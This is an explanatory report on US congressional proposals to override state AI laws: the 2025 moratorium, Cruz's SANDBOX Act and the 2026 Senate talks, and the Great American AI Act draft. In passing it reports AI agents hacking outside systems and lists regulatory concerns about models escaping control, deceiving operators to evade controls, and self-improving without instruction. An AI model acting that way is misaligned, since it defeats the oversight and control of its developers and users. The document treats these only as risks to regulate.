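# The Cruz and Obernolte proposals for federal AI rules that override state laws

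## State AI laws and the first attempts to override them

Since 2025, Republicans in the United States Congress have been trying to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California have led the effort. Cruz published a legislative framework and a bill called the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. None of these had become law by early December 2026. Before any of them appeared, Congress had considered banning state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

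### What preemption means

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains explicit preemptive language, from implied preemption, where courts infer Congress's intent from the structure and purpose of a federal law. The dispute over AI has mostly concerned express preemption, and therefore how the preemptive language is worded.

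A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because it displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and lets stricter ones stand. A ceiling forbids states to go further than the federal law. If Congress told AI companies to report serious accidents within 15 days, an existing state law requiring a report within 72 hours would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. Drafters can soften either kind with two tools described in a Duke University guide (2022): savings clauses, which list the state laws or lawsuits that Congress means to leave alone, and sunsets, which repeal a provision automatically after a set time.

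Small changes in the wording of a preemption clause can determine whether it overrides whole groups of state laws. The ban that Congress considered in 2025 covered state rules that "limit", "restrict" or otherwise "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* found it unclear whether this meant only laws aimed at AI or also general laws that affect it. The paper suggested that courts might choose the narrower reading, because they presume against preemption when a text is ambiguous. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a clause limited to the *development* of models would most affect laws about training and testing the most powerful models, and would mostly spare laws about how businesses use AI. Some laws about use could still be affected, because many state laws put duties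 on both the developer who builds a system and the deployer who uses it, and a rule about a finished product may force a company to train it differently.

### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety plan and follow it. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the plan covers the thresholds at which the company would judge a model capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it applies, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a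 report with each new frontier model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents", within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which is modeled on those laws but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other two laws has a comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

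Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI used in "consequential decisions" about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, but it never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the act three days later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Legislators then replaced it with a narrower act, SB 26-189, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties. Developers must give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell people when an automated decision-making system is involved, explain its role within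 30 days of an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer a meaningful human review.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Incident report due | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
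| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duties begin 1 January 2027 | No such duty | None | Penalties for deceptive trade practices |

The states have kept building on these laws while Congress debates overriding them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's financial regulator had opened registration for large developers. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would go further by requiring independent audits, and could limit the computing power that companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). California added two laws on AI auditing in September,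 AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the most discussed of the session.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap that emerged in SB 53's first year. The law did not cover the hacks, which involved OpenAI. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls the gap a mistake. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over incidents involving its models and served the company with a subpoena in late September.

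### The arguments for one standard and for state action

The case for a single standard starts from the fact that a company builds a model once and offers it in all fifty states, so each state's rules can affect a product made and sold mostly elsewhere. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, supporters expect preemption to lower compliance costs for startups and smaller firms, reduce legal uncertainty for businesses that adopt AI, and keep American companies from being handicapped against foreign rivals. In late 2025 S&P Global (2025) named Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce as backers of a moratorium on state rules. It also reported an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. That figure comes from an interested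 party, and it measures savings to the federal budget rather than the cost to companies of complying with state laws.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that Colorado planned to apply its rules from 1 January 2027, shortly after finishing them, and asked for at least twelve months instead. The Chamber also objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

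The Trump administration also contends that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, which is Congress's role. In November 2025, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", warning that China would otherwise catch up in AI.

The strength of the cost argument depends on which state laws are at issue. For frontier models, the burden of complying with several states' laws looks modest. The three statutes share their main thresholds and most of their duties, and Davis Polk advises developers to reuse their California procedures for New York. A company can handle the remaining differences, such as 72 hours against 15 days, by meeting the shorter deadline. Rules on automated decisions are a better example of the patchwork that businesses complain about. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares two sets of rules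 that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment, and they exempt many smaller businesses. Colorado's apply even when a system only helps guide a decision, provided it materially influences the outcome, and they cover organisations of every size, including nonprofits. An employer who hires in both states has to work through two definitions, two kinds of notice and two sets of rights.

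Governors and state legislators answer that nobody else is acting. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling, because many are captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). States can also act and revise their rules sooner, and Washington can learn from their experience. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53, argues that AI changes so fast that governments risk either locking in bad rules or acting too late, and that the law helps by producing evidence that later federal policy can use. Some support also comes from the right, with the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that outpaces prescriptive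 rules.

Colorado complicates the claim about speed because it passed a law early but repealed it two years later, before any of the law's duties had taken effect. Supporters of state action can reply that revision is supposed to work this way, though businesses that had spent those two years preparing for the old law may disagree.

### The 2025 moratorium

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with no federal standard to replace them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 13 May 2025. Republicans had put it in their budget reconciliation package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, because the Senate can pass such a package by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The House passed the package on 22 May by a single vote. The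 moratorium exempted some state laws, chiefly those that removed obstacles to AI or made it easier to deploy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars.

Senate rules keep provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal funding. His text of 5 June kept the ten-year length but made the pause a condition of funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Its author, Senator Maria Cantwell, is the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee and opposed the plan. A state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws, but that would have been expensive for a state with many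 unconnected rural households.

State officials of both parties objected, and in large numbers:

- On 16 May, 40 attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, wrote to Congress against the House version.
- On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states did the same.
- On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the leaders of the House and Senate to drop the provision.

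The governors' letter was probably the most awkward for Cruz, since it came from his own party and within days of the vote.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a particular stake in the moratorium because her state had passed a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and spared state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided that those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics immediately pointed out that this condition could undo much of the exemption, because almost any rule that binds a company burdens it in some way. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that states should keep the power to protect their citizens until Congress passed its own protections.

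Early on 1 July she forced a vote on an amendment to strike the moratorium. It passed 99–1, with Cruz in favour and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The count overstates the opposition, because once the compromise had failed, Republicans who favoured preemption had little reason to go on record for a provision that was about to lose. The day after the vote, state lawmakers were expecting another attempt at preemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

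### The defence bill, the executive order and the White House framework

Another attempt came in November, when House Republican leaders were considering preemption language for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump endorsed the idea a day after the first reports. In a letter opposing it, 280 state lawmakers wrote that "freezing state action now would stifle needed innovation in policy design" (quoted in The Verge Today's *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI*). Thirty-six attorneys general also sent a letter of opposition, and the final defence bill left preemption out.

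Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 instead. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The Justice Department was to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and cut off some BEAD money to the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for grounds in their existing powers to preempt state laws. By late June 2026, Jung found, only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the FCC's part in the plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The White House also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White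 House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

On 20 March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of requests for legislation. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", to shield developers from certain lawsuits and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency. States would keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and could still set rules for their own use of AI, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The technology industry praised the plan, but lawmakers in the states with the strictest AI laws criticised it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) noted that the plan put the federal government in conflict with Republican-led states as well as Democratic ones.

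## Cruz's legislative framework and the SANDBOX Act

On 10 September 2025, ten weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, Cruz released a broader plan, the "Legislative Framework for American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and introduced its first bill, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750). The framework called for an end to the patchwork of state AI laws, but Cruz did not say what federal rules would replace them. The SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations but would not override state laws. A year later Cruz was negotiating a different bill that combined preemption with federal safety duties, but the talks stalled before the November 2026 elections.

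### The five pillars

Cruz presented the framework at a hearing with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Nextgov's *Cruz unveils new AI framework as blueprint for future legislation* (2025) lists its five pillars:

1. Unleash American innovation and long-term growth. This pillar includes the SANDBOX Act, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and access to federal data for training AI.
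2. Protect free speech, particularly against foreign governments that try to censor Americans.
3. Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation.
4. Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans.
5. Defend human dignity.

The third pillar covers preemption and also targets foreign rules. In his opening remarks, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz said that the patchwork included "often-conflicting state AI regulations". But he did not say what a federal standard overriding state laws would contain, according to Roll Call (2025). Such a standard could replace state safety duties on developers with new federal ones, or it could only stop the states from acting, as the moratorium would have done. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, which supports the plan, acknowledged that only the sandbox bill had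 been written and that the other pillars were broad principles.

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test or sell a product for a limited time with certain rules waived or changed. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) one year to set up an AI sandbox covering the whole federal government. Companies could ask for relief from almost any federal agency's rules, including guidance documents and rules that Congress had expressly ordered the agency to write, but not from the statutes themselves. The law firm Steptoe calls this a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion, in which agencies would agree not to enforce certain rules against certain companies.

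Suppose an online lender wants to use an AI model to decide who gets a loan. A federal rule requires lenders to give specific reasons to the people they reject, but the model's decisions are hard to explain that way. The lender can apply under the SANDBOX Act if it is subject to federal jurisdiction and either has a business in the United States or plans to set one up within 180 days of signing a sandbox agreement.

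A lender applying for a waiver must identify the rule it wants waived, explain why it needs the waiver, and disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers. It must also describe a benefit, which is easy because making its own business more efficient would count. It must then explain why the benefits outweigh the risks and how it would reduce those risks. The Act recognises three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". Wrongly refusing a family a mortgage would probably not meet that definition, so an agency worried about such refusals would have to treat them as an unfair practice.

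OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agency in charge of the rule, in this case the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau must consult businesses and technical experts and decide within 90 days, though it can ask for one 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, the director of OSTP presumes that the bureau has no objection and may go ahead without it. When an application involves several agencies, each decides only about its own rules, so the company may get only part of what it requested.

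If the bureau refuses, it must explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm is, and why a partial or amended waiver would not solve the problem. It can also recommend changes that would make the application acceptable. The lender then has 60 days to revise the application, and the bureau has up to 60 more to review it again. The lender can instead appeal to the director of OSTP, who has 60 days to decide whether the lender has answered the bureau's concerns. If so, the application succeeds despite the bureau's refusal.

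A successful lender still has to sign an agreement with OSTP and the bureau. OSTP must supply the agreement within 45 days of approval. If the bureau approves the application at the first attempt, the lender could have its waiver in about five months. The waiver lasts two years and the lender can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the lender has broken the agreement and failed to fix the breach. The agencies have no formal say in renewals. The programme would end 12 years after it opened.

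During the waiver, the lender must tell customers on a public website that it is taking part in the programme. If the product is still being tested, the lender must warn them there that it may not work as intended. It must also explain on the site that the programme does not protect it from civil lawsuits, and where customers can complain. The lender must report any harmful incident to OSTP and the bureau within 72 hours, keep its records, and file reports near the start, middle and end of the first term. If it breaks the agreement, it has at least 30 days to correct the problem before the director can revoke the waiver.

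As long as the lender keeps to the agreement, no agency can fine it or suspend its licence for breaking the waived rule. Customers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order. But many federal rules can be enforced only by agencies, so if one of those were waived, nobody could enforce it against the company. The waiver might also help the lender less than it hoped, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons, and waiving the bureau's rule would not change that.

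The director of OSTP can also apply for waivers that no company has requested, if the director thinks they would advance AI in the United States. The relevant agency reviews these applications too. If it refuses, the director prepares a statement answering its objections, and the Act appears to let the director judge whether that answer is good enough. Once such a waiver is approved, anyone can apply to use it.

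Every year OSTP would report to Congress on who had received waivers, which rules they covered, how many consumers they affected, and what benefits and harms had followed. Each May it would also send a list of rules it thought Congress should amend or repeal for everyone. Congress could do this through a fast-tracked joint resolution. Committees would have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the resolution, and the House would debate it for two hours. Senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up, but the Act sets no limit on the Senate's debate of the resolution itself, so opponents might still be able to force a 60-vote threshold.

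### What the Act leaves to the states

The SANDBOX Act does not preempt state law. It lets companies obtain waivers only from federal rules, and under one clause the Act does not affect any law left out of a waiver. Its only subsection on the states directs OSTP to share information with similar state programmes, coordinate reviews and accept joint applications from companies that want both federal and state relief. A lender with a federal waiver would still have to meet any requirements that Colorado's new law on automated decisions places on it.

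Supporters and opponents of the Act have both credited it with a power over state law that it lacks. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* lists it among bills that "function as a moratorium" by blocking states from passing and enforcing AI laws. Alliance for the Future, which supports the Act, said that it "helps avoid a patchwork of state laws" in an endorsement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*. A company might argue in court that its federal waiver impliedly preempts a state rule on the same subject, but the Act's clause on other laws would make that argument difficult.

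The Act would have a much larger effect if Congress also passed the preemption that Cruz wants under his third pillar. On its own, the Act leaves state law in place, so if the federal government stops enforcing a rule against a company, a state with a similar rule can still enforce its own. With broad preemption, a company could get a waiver from the federal rule while the state was barred from enforcing its own. AI Now's description would fit that combination better than it fits the Act alone.

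### Objections and replies

Critics of the Act mainly object that it gives the White House too much control over rules that protect the public. OSTP is part of the president's office, and its director could approve a waiver that the responsible agency had refused. Critics warned that large technology companies could use this to strike favourable deals with the Trump administration. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) joined a letter opposing the bill and pointed out that waivers could last up to a decade.

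Cruz replied, "This is not some curious idea with no precedent," according to MeriTalk, which noted that more than 50 countries have used sandboxes. Cruz's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, shows that most of these precedents are narrower than his bill. Those countries have sandboxes for financial services, and Britain's 2016 programme, which Wyoming and Arizona copied, was also limited to financial technology. Britain's financial regulator runs its own sandbox, whereas Cruz's bill would let a White House office overrule the regulators. Utah set a closer precedent in 2021, when it opened a sandbox for all industries.

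Supporters see pressure on regulators as the bill's purpose. The Abundance Institute praised it for flipping "the burden onto regulators" and creating a route to permanent reform, and Americans for Tax Reform hoped it would produce a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way". R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* describes sandboxes more mildly, as a way to encourage creative policy changes where existing regulations or bureaucracy might hold back new AI products. Cruz also pointed to the Act's safeguards against health, safety and fraud risks.

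Meta, one of the large companies that critics have in mind, argued that the sandbox's broad scope would benefit many businesses and "not just a select few". The text partly supports this, since any eligible company can apply, and OSTP must publish its criteria for assessing risks and accept public comments on them. But the Act gives no preference to small firms, which may struggle to prepare applications and appeals. Congress would learn from the yearly report who had received waivers, perhaps many months after they took effect. The objection about White House control is harder to answer, because the bill lets the director overrule agencies.

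Democrats at the September hearing questioned Trump's order on political bias in AI and the administration's commitment to protecting water and energy resources. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *SANDBOX Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors from either party for Cruz's bill and no action after its introduction.

### The 2026 Senate talks

In September 2026 Cruz was working on a more ambitious bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and Thune and Klobuchar had moved a related AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Pressure to act had also grown after AI agents hacked outside systems and researchers left leading companies and publicly warned about the technology.

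The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They also wanted to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. It was still unclear what would count as "reasonable".

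The same bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. This preemption was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would probably have threatened the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois more than Colorado's law on automated decisions. The bill would also have imposed federal duties, which Cruz's framework had not specified. On X, Cruz described the goal as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

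Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given feedback in the past but was outside the negotiations by mid-September. She opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (December 2025), she had criticised the order's "overly broad preemption" and called for a bipartisan national framework instead.

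Outside groups also pressed the Senate to protect state laws. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), signed a letter with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor rather than a ceiling. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

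The talks quickly lost momentum. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By the next day, the negotiators were disagreeing over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On 15 September, Cruz told reporters that his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, when a committee amends and votes on a bill, but that he did not know whether the two parties would agree.

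By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar had said that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). He blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Time was also short, since the House planned to meet for only one week before the election. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that the government already had enough power over AI companies, so senators who made difficult concessions could not be confident that he would sign the result.

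### The AI Safety Board bill and Cantwell's principles

On 29 September, the day that news of the standstill broke, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting, and Cruz did. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what Warner's bill would have done:

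- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

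Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible". Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would really put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey also spoke in favour, saying the bill could be part of a more comprehensive approach.

Cruz said that he shared concerns about AI safety but that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws" and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties.

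Cruz's concern about concentrated power is in tension with the SANDBOX Act, which would let a single White House official overrule an agency. Courts could review some of that official's decisions. Still, Cruz seems more worried about officials who can restrict AI companies than about officials who can exempt them from rules. His objection to Warner's bill was also partly to its design, since he and Klobuchar had discussed giving the commerce secretary new powers, with courts as a check.

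Cantwell published her own six-point framework on 7 October. Under it, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards for frontier models, covering risks such as loss of control and agents that escape secure testing environments. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. An aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside testers might look at whether agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

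Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The framework also covered children's use of AI, worker training and the use of AI in consequential decisions. Cantwell's position had changed somewhat since earlier in the year, when she cosponsored a bill by the Republican Todd Young that called for voluntary testing standards. Her framework had no legislative text and left the penalties for later negotiation.

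Supporters of preemption quickly pressed Cantwell on state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". Cantwell's earlier comments suggest she might accept some preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard. Cruz would then have to accept mandatory federal rules much tougher than the "light-touch" approach he had proposed in 2025.

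## Obernolte's Great American AI Act draft

Before writing a preemption bill, Obernolte chaired the House task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force began work in February 2024 and had 24 members, half from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Its report of 17 December 2024 had 253 pages and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). The report described preemption as a tool Congress could use, but warned that it raised complex legal and policy questions. It recommended studying existing federal and state rules and did not ask Congress to override state AI laws.

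Obernolte went further in 2025 by supporting the moratorium. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that he also tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that she acted because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The two released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before being formally introduced as a bill. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California backed its release. Much of the 269-page text came from earlier bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen, of which Obernolte had sponsored four and Lieu two. Besides its rules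 for frontier models, the draft would fund AI education and research, require employers to disclose when AI contributes to mass layoffs, and extend a law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

### What Section 121 would block

The preemption clause, Section 121 of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar state and local governments from making, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years after enactment. Development means what a developer does before deploying a model, including setting the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release.

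The clause has three exceptions:

- **General laws:** States could enforce laws that bind everyone and do not single out AI. People could also still bring common-law claims, such as a lawsuit over a defective product.
- **Deployment and use:** States could regulate what happens once a model is deployed, including how companies distribute, offer and use products based on it.
- **Powers under the Act:** States could use the enforcement powers that the Act gives them, and pass laws to support that work.

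Because the clause applies to "any" model, it covers many more models than the federal rules that would replace state law. A state could not regulate how a small startup trains a modest model, even though the draft's main federal duties would apply only to companies with frontier models.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains which laws the sponsors had in mind. The draft would "federalize" the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois by replacing them with similar national duties. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Federal watermarking standards would be voluntary. But the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and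 preempting it, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out, and in both cases the state would lose the power to enforce its law.

The line between development and use is hard to draw for a law like Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which places duties on companies that operate chatbots. The law appears to regulate use, but it also regulates development if a company can comply only by training its chatbot differently. Bullock thinks courts might strike down such a law, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing.

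Idaho would still have a reasonable defence, because the preemption clause in the meat case was broader than Section 121 and the draft expressly protects state rules on offering AI products. DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to survive. Companies and states might spend much of the three years arguing about this in court.

### The federal rules for frontier developers

The federal duties closely follow those in the state frontier laws and use the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains a model above that threshold would be a frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year, and a large frontier developer if they had more than $500 million.

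Large developers would have to publish a safety plan within a year of enactment and follow it. The plan would address much the same topics as those required by the state laws, including how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The draft also sets nearly the same thresholds for a catastrophe as the state laws and covers three ways a model could cause one: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Frontier developers of any size would also have to publish a report with each new frontier model.

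The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would run much of the system. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for it, compared with its current $15 million. Frontier developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards or a loss of control. If someone's life or physical safety was in imminent danger, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

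CAISI would also license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would audit large developers every six months. An IVO would check whether the developer was following the law and its own safety plan, and whether its safeguards were adequate. The draft defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be very hard to judge, because an auditor might have to weigh a model's likely contribution to medicine against a small chance that it helps someone start a pandemic, and the draft gives no method for comparing the two.

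Developers who broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A large developer that published its safety plan 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and audit reports, and could sue for the same penalties as the federal attorney general. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

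Under the draft, a developer could be fined for failing to hire an auditor or refusing it access, but Bullock found no clear penalty for ignoring an auditor's advice to improve weak safeguards. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety plans, which could partly fill this gap.

The draft would protect employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law. Those who won their cases could get their jobs back with double back pay. The protection would not cover reports of a serious danger that broke no law. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, does cover such reports, according to Bullock. Obernolte sponsors the House bill of that name, so the draft offers less protection than he has supported elsewhere.

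The table compares the draft with the state laws, based partly on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

| | Great American AI Act draft | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue for any frontier duties | $50 million | None |
| Catastrophic harm | Can build up over several incidents | Must come from a single incident |
| Critical safety incidents | No actual harm needed, but deceiving the developer to evade controls is not listed | Deception to evade controls is included |
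| Incident report due | 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Yearly in Illinois, with no licensing system |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million in California, up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |
| Notice to employees of whistleblower rights | Not required | Required in California and Illinois |

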